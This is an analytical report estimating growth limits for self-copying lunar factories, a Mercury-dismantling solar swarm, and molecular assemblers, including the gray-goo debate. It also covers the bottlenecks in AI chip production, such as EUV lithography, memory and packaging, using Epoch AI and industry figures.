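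The estimated cost of launching the 12 tons to low Earth orbit is about $0.5 billion, at $10,000 per kilogram and with four kilograms in orbit for each one landed. At the same prices, launching 4,100 tons of vitamin parts would cost $164 billion. The team expected launches on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket to cost $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram, and since 2018 it has flown at list prices in roughly that range. The estimate omits the cost of landing the hardware, paying the remote operators and developing the technology. Development is likely to cost far more than launch, since it includes creating robots that can build and run a chip plant without people.

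Metzger and colleagues use these results to argue for starting soon. If the industry's energy use tripled every year after it became self-sufficient, it would overtake that of the United States in 11 years and reach a million times the U.S. level 12 years later. They warn that the first nation to control such an industry could keep its lead indefinitely. This extrapolation is much weaker than the 12-ton estimate because it assumes that growth would continue at the same rate after the industry moved to the asteroids, where sunlight is weaker and supply lines are far longer. An essay in The Space Review had already called the economics of long asteroid-mining expeditions suspicious.

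### What engineers have built

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, wants to avoid importing chips by not using any. His 2017 paper, *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, proposes 3D-printed electric motors controlled by vacuum tubes, which need only nickel, tungsten, glass and a few other materials that the Moon can supply. He starts from the RepRap, a hobbyist 3D printer that prints its own plastic parts but not its motors, metal rods or electronics. A related paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, concludes that complete self-replicating machines are "within reach".

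By 2017 his group had made motors with printed magnetic cores and a flat motor with coils etched using light, but someone still had to assemble them by hand. The group had not printed any electronics, though a circuit of two artificial neurons had steered a small rover around obstacles. Scaling this up looks very difficult. ENIAC, an American computer from 1945, used about 18,000 tubes, weighed 27 tons and had far less computing power than the cheapest chip in a toy. A tube-based factory would avoid importing chips but would have to build a great deal of hardware to replace them.

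Ellery also calculates that one machine on the Moon could become about a million in six years if each machine makes two copies every six months, a rate he chose for illustration. He argues from this that self-replication overcomes discounting, the practice of giving future income less weight, because output grows faster than the discount rate reduces its value. The arithmetic is correct, but investors care about revenue, and a millionfold increase in output would drive down the price of almost anything the machines could sell.

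Work on the Moon is at a much earlier stage. In March 2025 a commercial lander carried a NASA drill to the south polar region to look for ice, but the lander tipped over, and the drill could move but not reach the soil. NASA cancelled its ice-prospecting rover VIPER in 2024, then hired Blue Origin in 2025 to deliver it in 2027. China scheduled Chang'e 7, a mission to search for polar ice, for 2026. Blue Origin has made solar cells on Earth from imitation lunar soil and planned to test the process in simulated lunar conditions in 2026. By the end of 2025, nobody had extracted metal or oxygen from soil on the Moon, so every throughput figure for lunar industry came from designs or from tests on Earth.

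Interest has revived all the same. Elon Musk said in February 2026 that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon, and proposed data centres in orbit could provide a market for lunar manufacturing.

### Dismantling Mercury

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford, took the energy feedback loop to its extreme in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They found that a civilisation could launch probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output. If spreading is that easy, the absence of visible aliens is harder to explain. To capture the energy, they proposed taking Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors.

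The calculation begins with one square kilometre of solar collectors, which convert a third of the sunlight they receive into energy. A tenth of that energy lifts material off Mercury, and the rest is used for processing or lost. The calculation assumes that half of Mercury's mass is usable and that turning material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years. It also assumes full closure, meaning that machines do all the work and import nothing. Under these assumptions, Mercury would be dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

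In less than three days, a solar collector made from Mercury's rock would generate as much energy as it took to launch the rock. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at the planet's distance, comes to about 4 kilograms per square metre. Accelerating a kilogram to escape velocity takes 9 megajoules, or 90 megajoules at 10% efficiency. Each square metre of collector needs 8 kilograms of rock, which takes 720 megajoules to launch, and delivers about 3 kilowatts.

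If energy payback were the only limit, the swarm could double every two days. With a five-year delay, the doubling time is about eight months and the job takes roughly 40 years. (Armstrong and Sandberg count in five-year cycles, which gives slightly faster growth.) If energy payback took ten times longer, the job would take about 60 years. Halving the delay instead would cut the job from 40 years to about 22. The result therefore depends mainly on the five-year figure, which has no practical experience behind it.

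Waste heat looks like a much tighter limit than energy. Removing the planet in four years at 90 megajoules per kilogram means using about 3 gigawatts for every square metre of its surface. If nine tenths of that became heat on the ground, the surface would have to reach around 15,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even if machines did most of the processing in space, where radiators can be larger than the planet, a launcher that wasted only a tenth of its own energy would keep the ground at nearly 5,000 K, hot enough to boil iron. If the surface could run no hotter than 1,000 K and had to radiate the launcher's waste heat by itself, removing the planet would take about 2,000 years.

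A delay of 2,000 years makes no difference to the argument about aliens, who have had billions of years to spread, but it matters a great deal if the 31 years are cited as evidence of how fast an industry could grow.

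## How fast could self-copying molecular machines spread?

The Mercury calculation allows five years to turn rock into a working solar collector. Far smaller machines might copy themselves in minutes, because their parts move such short distances. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler based both a manufacturing proposal and a warning on this possibility.

Drexler argued in 1981 that a machine could hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot, so that they bond only there. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he named such a device an assembler in 1986 and published a detailed technical analysis, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. The nearest natural equivalent is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that links amino acids into proteins by following genetic instructions. Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA study of lunar factories,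 writes in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) that a ribosome makes one kind of chemical bond, whereas an assembler with interchangeable tools might make several and so build a much wider range of things.

A molecular assembler could build another assembler. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The idea became known as gray goo, although Drexler noted that replicators able to outcompete living things need not be gray or gooey.

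### Nineteen million years or 79 doublings

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought self-copying molecular machines were impossible. He began his argument in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 Scientific American article, by calculating how fast one assembler could work. At a billion atoms a second, it would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years, to place a mole of atoms (6 × 10²³ atoms, or 12 grams of carbon).

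Copying removes this obstacle. Since 2⁷⁹ is about 6 × 10²³, one machine becomes a mole of machines after 79 doublings. If each machine contains a billion atoms and places a billion atoms a second, each doubling takes one second and all 79 take 79 seconds. The machines would then weigh about 12,000 tonnes if they were made of carbon. Smalley pointed out that one minute of copying would produce enough machines to place a mole of atoms in less than a millisecond.

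Drexler and several colleagues replied that Smalley's machines were a thousand times too fast. *Nanosystems* had proposed a million operations a second, and they said that machines running at a billion would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. That seems about right for a dense mass of machines. If building a kilogram of machine releases 100 MJ of heat, as Drexler estimated, machines that copy themselves every second give off 100 megawatts per kilogram, enough to warm them by 1,000 K in about 8 milliseconds if the heat is trapped. But the correction does little to change the scenario, because at a million atoms a second the 79 doublings still take only 22 hours.

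### Where 100 seconds comes from

An assembler's copying time is the number of atoms in it divided by the number it can place each second. In Drexler's design, the tip of the assembler's arm moves at one centimetre a second and each stroke covers 10 nanometres (billionths of a metre), so the arm makes a million strokes a second. At the same speed, an arm with a one-metre stroke would take 100 seconds per stroke. Drexler stated the general rule in letters he exchanged with Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Moving parts that are a million times smaller work a million times as often, and a factory's output per unit of mass rises by the same factor. This is why a lunar factory might take a year to copy itself and an assembler a few minutes.

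Freitas estimated the machine's atom count from its parts list. An arm has about 4 million atoms, or 8 million with its supports, so two arms with supports have 16 million. A mechanical computer roughly as capable as Intel's first microprocessor adds 70 million. The whole machine would fit in a cube 88 nanometres across, about the size of a virus. At a million atoms a second, it could place its own 86 million atoms in 86 seconds, which Freitas rounds to 100. A machine with a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds. Drexler also estimated that a larger manufacturing system would take 1,000 seconds to produce its own mass. The fastest bacteria take 900 to 1,200 seconds to copy themselves.

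The 100-second machine is probably too small to copy itself in the wild. Its memory tape would hold about 40 kilobytes, or 320,000 bits, and Freitas concedes that a full description of the machine could be considerably longer. Freitas and Merkle put the description of the bacterium *E. coli* at 9.3 million bits. A tape holding that much at the same density would take up nearly seven times as much space as the rest of the machine. A factory could avoid the problem by broadcasting instructions to its assemblers, but a machine loose in a forest would have to carry its own. If its arms had to build the longer tape too, copying would take more than ten minutes, not far from the 1,000-second figure.

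### Can anyone build one?

Smalley made two objections to assemblers. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that controlling a reaction requires controlling every atom near it, and a space one nanometre across has no room for that many manipulators. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that atoms would stick to the manipulator instead of being released in the right place.

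Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already held in place by their bonds. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine could fix one to a surface and bring the other to it on a single tip. Researchers had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument whose needle can move individual atoms. Ribosomes also build precise molecules without fat or sticky fingers, so neither problem can be as fundamental as Smalley claimed.

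In the 2003 letters, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that the enzymes we know need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his machines would work without a liquid, using conveyors and positioning arms to bring molecules together. Smalley doubted that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably that way. Freitas and Merkle later addressed this objection with a computational study. In a report published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Freitas said they had defined 53 reaction sequences, with 252 steps, for making diamond, graphene and the tools that would build them. This is a serious answer to Smalley's objection, but so far the sequences exist mostly in simulation.

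The National Research Council, which advises the United States government, took a middle position. Its report *A Matter of Size* (2006) says that making large objects this way would require a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency. The committee noted theoretical arguments that engineers could eventually achieve all three, but concluded that the reliability of such systems was very difficult to predict. It added that there seemed to be no experiments to support any prediction, and recommended doing some.

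Error rates matter a great deal for a machine that copies itself. Suppose an assembler must place 100 million atoms to copy itself and misplaces one in ten million. The average copy then has ten errors, and only about one copy in 22,000 has none. Some errors would be harmless, but others would stop the copy from reproducing. Drexler's calculations put the error rate for one type of reaction at one in 10¹⁵, which would make the problem negligible, but nobody has confirmed that rate by testing a machine.

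Experiments were far from that standard in 2006. The committee described work from two years earlier in which researchers placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, which required a nearly flawless surface and an atomically sharp needle. Nobody has built an assembler yet, although Zyvex, a company founded to build the first one, had hoped to have it by about 2006, and Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019 by extrapolating from the history of larger replicators.

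### Two hours to consume the biosphere

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is the most thorough account of what a runaway assembler could do. Ecophagy is his word for the consumption of the biosphere. Freitas, then at Zyvex, wrote the paper shortly after the computer scientist Bill Joy publicized the danger in Wired magazine.

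Rocks contain too little usable energy to feed such machines, but living matter supplies both carbon and fuel. Freitas estimates that the biosphere weighs 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and is about 23 percent carbon, enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines made mainly of carbon. A single machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. If every new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the total mass grows as

M(t) = M₀ × exp(t/τ),

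where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the copying time. The mass must grow by a factor of 7 × 10³², whose natural logarithm is 76, so the time needed is 76 × τ. With a copying time of 100 seconds, that comes to 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts work, the same growth takes 109 doublings of 100 seconds each, or three hours. At 1,000 seconds per copy, it takes between 21 and 30 hours, so Drexler's "matter of days" follows easily from his assumptions if copying time is the only limit.

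Freitas then added other limits, including the time the machines would take to reach their food. The wind would carry them at about 10 metres a second, so they would take three to four weeks to spread around the world from a single release. With 10,000 evenly spaced releases, they would take six hours, and with a million, 40 minutes. Travel time would therefore slow an accident, which starts in one place, but would barely slow an attacker with enough aircraft to release the machines in many places.

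Scarce elements could also slow copying, by the same reasoning as the extraction ratio for lunar soil. The published designs contain 3.65 to 7.98 percent sulphur, while the human body, which Freitas uses to represent living matter, contains 0.197 percent. Waiting for enough sulphur would make copying 19 to 41 times slower. At the upper end, the two hours would become three and a half days. Sulphur would also limit the amount of machinery the biosphere could supply to between a tenth and a quarter of the carbon limit. This offers little protection, because the machines would have to take apart all living matter to collect the sulphur, and a careful designer could probably use less of it.

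The machines would also have to consume the biosphere faster than plants grow back. Freitas estimates that this minimum rate is between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere a year.

### Waste heat

Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas adopts Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of machine releases 100 MJ, so machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds give off a megawatt per kilogram. Freitas treats Earth as a nearly black sphere without greenhouse gases. The heat it can radiate into space, beyond what it receives from the Sun, is then

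H = 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts,

where T is the surface temperature in kelvins. Without the machines, H is zero and the temperature is 281 K. At 300 K, which is 19 degrees warmer, H is 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts.

The machines reach that output in less than two hours, when they weigh about 50 billion kg, or only 0.001 percent of the mass of the biosphere. From then on they can add mass only at a constant rate, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. Freitas says the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. He says they would take about 20 months if the machines had to keep the warming to 4°C, which he thought was close to what climate monitoring would detect immediately.

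Once heat limits how fast the machines can spread, the speed of their arms hardly matters. Machines that took 1,000 seconds to copy themselves would finish less than a day later than machines that took 100 seconds.

Freitas's estimate of seven months is too long on his own assumptions. At 300 K, Earth can shed the heat from making 520 million kg of machines a second. At that rate, making 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of them, the mass of the entire biosphere, would take 111 days. Freitas reached seven months by assigning all that heat to the last doubling, then doubling the time to allow for the earlier ones, which the 111 days already cover. If the biosphere has only enough carbon for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines, the process takes 26 days at 300 K, or a little under five months with warming held to 4°C.

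Other simplifications make Freitas's estimate too short. The formula spreads the heat over the whole globe, but nearly all living matter is on land, which covers only 30 percent of Earth's surface. If none of the heat reached the sea, the 26 days would become nearly three months. He estimates that a more realistic figure for how well Earth's surface radiates heat would lengthen the last doubling by another 40 percent. So a few weeks to a few months is a fair reading of his account at 300 K, if 100 MJ per kilogram is right.

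### Finney's objection

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in online discussions of nanotechnology, replied within days in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He thanked Freitas for adding numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but rejected the conclusion that the danger was manageable. The 20-month case assumes that the machines are trying to avoid notice. Finney called this absurd because people would notice the loss of New York before they noticed a rise in the planet's temperature.

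Finney's main objection was to the energy figure. The time available is directly proportional to the energy released per kilogram. Drexler had given 100 MJ for designs in which saving energy was not a priority, but someone designing machines to escape detection would make it a priority. By Freitas's figures, green plants already need only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Finney calculated that at 10 MJ, the time available would fall from seven months to about three weeks.

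The table applies this scaling to several estimates, with Earth at 300 K. Freitas and Merkle give the energy figures for *E. coli* and for the assembler they designed. The last column applies the carbon limit and counts the heat only once.

| Energy released per kg | Basis | Time by Freitas's method | Time with the carbon limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MJ | Drexler's estimate for nearly reversible chemistry | 6 hours | under 1 hour |
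| 10 MJ | Finney's example | 3 weeks | 2.6 days |
| 48 MJ | *E. coli* growing on glucose | 4 months | 12 days |
| 100 MJ | Drexler's estimate for ordinary designs | 7 months | 26 days |
| 3,800–15,000 MJ | Merkle–Freitas assembler | 24–95 years | 3–11 years |

(These times start when heat becomes the binding constraint. In the top row, copying would take longer than shedding the heat if the carbon limit applies.)

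The answer thus ranges from hours to decades depending on the energy figure, which nobody has measured for any assembler. The last row is the only one based on a design for a complete artificial machine. Wood releases about 19 MJ per kilogram when it burns, so this assembler would have to burn at least 200 kg of wood for each kilogram it added. By the time it ran out of fuel, it would have turned at most half a percent of the biosphere into machines and burned the rest.

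Finney was right that the result depends on one uncertain number, but he went too far in adding that machines using 0.1 MJ per kilogram would finish in minutes, perhaps in as little as 76 seconds. The 76-second figure comes from a calculation that ignores heat and assumes a copying time of one second, which Freitas considered probably unachievable. After an accident in one place, the wind would also need about three weeks to carry the machines around the world, so using much less than 10 MJ per kilogram would do little to speed their spread.

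### Bradbury's defence

Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed drafts of the paper, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He agreed that the 20-month case was unrealistic and said its purpose was to define limits. He defended the 100 MJ figure by arguing that early assemblers would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve. He also knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient, since chemistry that wastes little energy has to proceed slowly.

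The point about early machines looks sound, given how much energy the Merkle–Freitas assembler would use. The trade-off between speed and efficiency helps his case less, because slower copying delays the spread very little when heat is the limit. Machines that used 10 MJ per kilogram could take 200 times as long to copy themselves as the 100-second machine and still consume the biosphere within 26 days. Slow copying would protect the biosphere only if each copy took many hours.

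Finney had also complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as easy. The proposed defence would use about 10²¹ tiny robots to inspect every plant and animal cell roughly once a year. Finney argued that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the attackers in the calculation were less efficient than grass. Bradbury replied that monitoring could start with heat and gas measurements that were already possible, and become more sophisticated as the threat did. He added that destruction takes little energy compared with precise construction. For example, a neutron beam would need much less energy to wreck an assembler than someone had spent building it.

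He acknowledged that having 20 months of warning instead of seven would make little difference. Governments that had stockpiled weapons against the machines could deploy them in days or weeks, and 20 months would not save those that had not taken the threat seriously. The case for safety therefore depends more on preparation than on thermodynamics.

### Killing before consuming

In *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, a post to another mailing list, Peter McCluskey (2000) suggested that the machines could carry heat from the edge of the spreading mass to areas they had already consumed. This would help with local overheating, but it wouldn't remove the planetary limit, because Earth would still have to absorb or radiate the heat.

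His other suggestion, that the machines could destroy living matter without converting all of it, is a stronger objection to Freitas's account. They could turn 10 percent of it into new machines, then cut up the other 90 percent and store it for later. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as the heat calculation suggests. He argued that the relevant limit is the energy needed to disable living things and to build the machines that do it.

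Freitas also calculates that, in an attack on a human body, machines weighing 0.06 percent as much as the person could kill in one second. The mass required falls with the square root of the time allowed, so for death within a day it is about two millionths of body weight. The same fraction of the biosphere is about 10 billion kg, well below the 50 billion kg at which heat becomes the limiting factor. Wood and soil bacteria are very different from human flesh, so the comparison is rough, but it also suggests that heat might not slow machines designed to kill organisms instead of eating them.

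Machines that run on sunlight also avoid the heat limit, because Earth receives that energy anyway. Freitas considers airborne machines that build themselves from carbon dioxide and other gases in the air. Each would take about 46 minutes to copy itself, and together they would blot out the Sun in two days. They would then shade one another, and their numbers would stop growing exponentially. If instruments first detected them when they covered 1 percent of the sky, only three and a half hours would remain before it went dark. Sensitive dust monitors might in principle detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final number, but that would still leave only about 14 hours. Freitas proposes a defence in which a fleet of robots drags fine nets through the air, but one sweep of the atmosphere would take 24 hours, too long to prevent darkness even if the robots were already in place.

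He nevertheless concluded that all the cases he examined allow early detection, and recommended continuous infrared monitoring from satellites, research into defences, and an immediate moratorium on artificial life built as hardware that can forage for itself. McCluskey answered that AIDS, wildfires and military invasions had all done great harm despite early warning. He saw no obvious reason to expect defensive technology to improve faster than the means of attack. Bradbury found some reassurance in biology, since no single organism had taken over the living world. That history is encouraging about accidents, but it includes no replicator that someone designed to take over.

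### From loose replicators to factories

Drexler had moved away from free-living assemblers by 2003. He told Smalley that molecular manufacturing would use desktop factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Conveyors inside the factory would carry molecular parts to fixed machines, which would join them into larger and larger pieces. He and Chris Phoenix argued in a 2004 paper that this approach was safer. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes a factory of this kind that should be able to duplicate itself.

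A desktop factory would need purified chemicals, electricity and cooling, so it could not use a forest for materials and energy, but it could still multiply very fast. If copying took 100 MJ per kilogram, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would draw 100 kilowatts. A large power station supplying a gigawatt could run 10 tonnes of such factories, and a single factory could multiply to that total mass in under four hours. Further growth would require more electricity.

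## How many AI chips can the world make each year?

Factories that make AI chips take two to three years to build, and none makes its own machinery, unlike a hypothetical nanofactory that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Chip factories depend on suppliers in several countries, and the slowest supplier limits how fast AI's computing power can grow.

Analysts measure that computing power, or compute, either in H100-equivalents or by the gigawatts (GW) of power that a data centre full of chips would draw. One H100-equivalent is the compute of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022.

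### From wafer to server

Factories make AI chips by building up circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest layers need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30 percent increase in 2028, to about 110. By October the company expected demand to exceed its planned supply in both years, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

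Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained in a March 2026 podcast interview why ASML cannot simply build more machines. Each machine's light comes from droplets of tin that a laser hits three times in flight, and about 18 nearly perfect mirrors focus it. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute parts. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

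The next link in the supply chain is the leading-edge factory. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could process 2.2 million wafers a year with its two most advanced processes, 5nm and 3nm. Epoch expected the industry's leading-edge output to grow by only 5 to 20 percent a year. At the time this hardly limited AI chip production, because two million H100s would use about 5 percent of TSMC's 5nm capacity, and AI chips could take the rest from phone and laptop chips. Patel says that room to expand is now gone. He says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

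AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of ordinary memory chips, or DRAM, placed right beside the processor. In 2024 Epoch cited a forecast of 45 percent annual growth in HBM output to 2028. Upcurious' newsletter post *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* forecasts that AI will use 20 percent of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026. If so, existing factories could support at most five times as much AI hardware, even if nobody else bought any memory. The post also reports that memory prices have risen 40 to 70 percent and that a new factory will not produce wafers until the second half of 2028.

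Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC planned to raise its capacity for this step from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024. It then planned to grow capacity by 60 percent a year, which would give nearly 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and HBM, not the processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Patel thinks packaging is much easier to expand than chip-making.

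Assembly into servers is the quickest stage. Epoch AI allows about four months between the sale of a chip and its first use in a Chinese data centre. For the chain as a whole, Epoch found in October 2026 that the compute of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Some of this growth comes from better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs (the AI chips Broadcom makes with Google) that Broadcom shipped rose by 65 percent, while their total compute doubled to two million H100-equivalents.

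### Epoch's 2024 forecast

Epoch's 2024 estimates came from a study of whether the compute used to train the largest AI models could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that pace, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took. Few technologies have grown so fast. Mobile phone use, for example, only doubled each year at its peak.

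The study was a resource account like those for reactors and lunar factories. Epoch estimated how much electricity, chips, data and time would be available by 2030, worked out the largest training run each would allow, and took the smallest. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips.

To estimate chip supply, Epoch assumed that production of AI processors would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. It also assumed that one developer would own 10 to 40 percent of the world's stock, use about 80 percent of its share for training, and train for two to nine months. The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations.

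A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 20 million of them working at 40 percent of full speed would finish in about five months. If one developer can get at most a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million.

The world is on course to pass that number early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies that roughly 10 million were added that year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about 25 million in 2026 and 62 million in 2027, bringing the total to just over 100 million by the end of 2027.

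AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted 100 million by the same date. It started from 10 million and assumed growth of 2.25-fold a year. Epoch's later data suggest that the starting figure was too high and the growth rate too low, errors that roughly cancel. The forecast also assumed that the average chip would get 1.35 times better each year. If so, 2.5-fold annual growth in compute means the number of chips is growing by about 85 percent a year, near the top of the range Epoch gave in 2024.

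Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow four- to fivefold a year while the world's stock of compute grows only 2.3-fold. Training runs can outgrow the stock for a while because the largest run uses only about 2.5 percent of it while under way. At those rates, its share would reach a quarter in three to four years. A single developer could hardly get more than a quarter, so from then on the largest runs could grow little faster than the stock unless developers made them longer.

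### A ceiling set by lithography

Patel offers a way to estimate how far chip production can grow. By his figures, one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips takes about 3.5 machines working for a year.

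The machines last for many years, so each year's shipments increase the number of chips the world can make annually. The 65 machines due in 2026 will raise the ceiling on annual output by about 19 GW. Patel estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines. The table starts from 275 and adds ASML's planned output, with another 30 percent rise assumed for 2029.

| Year | EUV machines at start of year | Most AI chips they could make (GW a year) | AI chips made if current growth continues (GW a year) |
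|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 79 | 20 |
| 2027 | 340 | 97 | 39 |
| 2028 | 425 | 121 | 76 |
| 2029 | 535 | 153 | 149 |
| 2030 | 680 | 193 | 290 |

The last column is a rough extrapolation from the 25 million H100-equivalents estimated for 2026. In Epoch's 2024 study, an H100 needed 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and chips were becoming 28 percent more efficient each year. That gives about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2026, or 20 GW in all. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, that total nearly doubles annually.

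On these numbers, current growth would reach the ceiling around the end of 2029 even if every EUV machine were used only for AI chips. If half of the machines kept making chips for phones, laptops and other uses, growth would reach the ceiling in 2028. This agrees with Patel's view that lithography will become the binding constraint in 2028 or 2029.

After that, growth would continue more slowly. The ceiling in the table rises by about 26 percent a year. If chips also keep getting 28 percent more efficient each year, compute could grow by about 60 percent a year, doubling about every year and a half instead of every nine months.

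ASML plans to make more machines than Patel expected. He assumed it would make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, but it may reach 110 in 2028. The difference is small compared with the number of machines already in use. Patel's estimate for 2030 is 200 GW a year from 700 machines, which is close to the table's estimate.

The speed of the machines matters much more. Live in the Future's blog post *Semiconductor Math* cites a 2018 ASML rule of thumb that one machine can expose a single layer on 45,000 wafers a month, and suggests 55,000 to 60,000 for newer models. These figures imply 2.8 to 3.7 machines per gigawatt, so Patel's 3.5 is reasonable. But the post also gives a rated speed of 230 wafers an hour for the current model, three times what Patel assumes. Factories run well below the rated speed, partly because many layers need more light than the rating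 allows for. If they could reach it, the ceiling would triple and something else would run short first. ASML already sells upgrades that speed up existing machines, but Patel left them out for simplicity.

Memory shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. In July, ASML told investors that memory makers were adding capacity and using more EUV layers on each wafer, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). With more layers, a gigawatt of chips would need more EUV passes.

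Factory space may run short even sooner than lithography. The interview with Patel used a round figure of 150,000 wafers a month for the world's 3nm output. If all those wafers went into AI chips, they would supply about 33 GW a year, less than the 39 GW in the table for 2027. Other processes could make up the difference, but a new factory started now would open too late to help.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Patel puts the price of 3.5 EUV machines at about $1.2 billion, while the one-gigawatt data centre they supply costs about $50 billion. Chipmakers could pay far more for each machine and still profit. Patel attributes slow growth partly to the caution of equipment makers, who have been through many booms and busts. ASML seems to have some room to expand, because it told investors that its plans fit inside existing buildings and need no new clean rooms.

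Chipmakers could also make AI chips with older 7nm processes, which do not need EUV. Patel thinks this might happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects the results to be poor. A large model runs on hundreds of chips at once, and data moves between chips far more slowly than within one. If each chip does less, more data has to move between chips.

### China has the power but not the chips

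The binding constraint differs by country. Patel says that in the United States it was first packaging, then power, and is now chips. China is building power stations so quickly that *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes electricity as China's edge over the United States. But export controls keep EUV machines and Nvidia's best chips out of China. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, though not many.

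In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one site for Epoch. The site is a large campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. They then worked out which Huawei chips had been on sale when each building opened.

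Cottier and Bye estimate that the three working buildings at Horinger hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. An Ascend 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's current B200 and B300 have about two and a half times as much. Together, the chips at Horinger are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

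Epoch AI's directory page *Huawei Horinger* assumes that only about 76 percent of the site's server space is in use, based on the reported rate for the surrounding district. The empty space is consistent with a shortage of chips, although data centres leave racks empty for other reasons too. Epoch expects a fourth building to open in December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028. The fifth would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, which is less compute per megawatt than the site has now.

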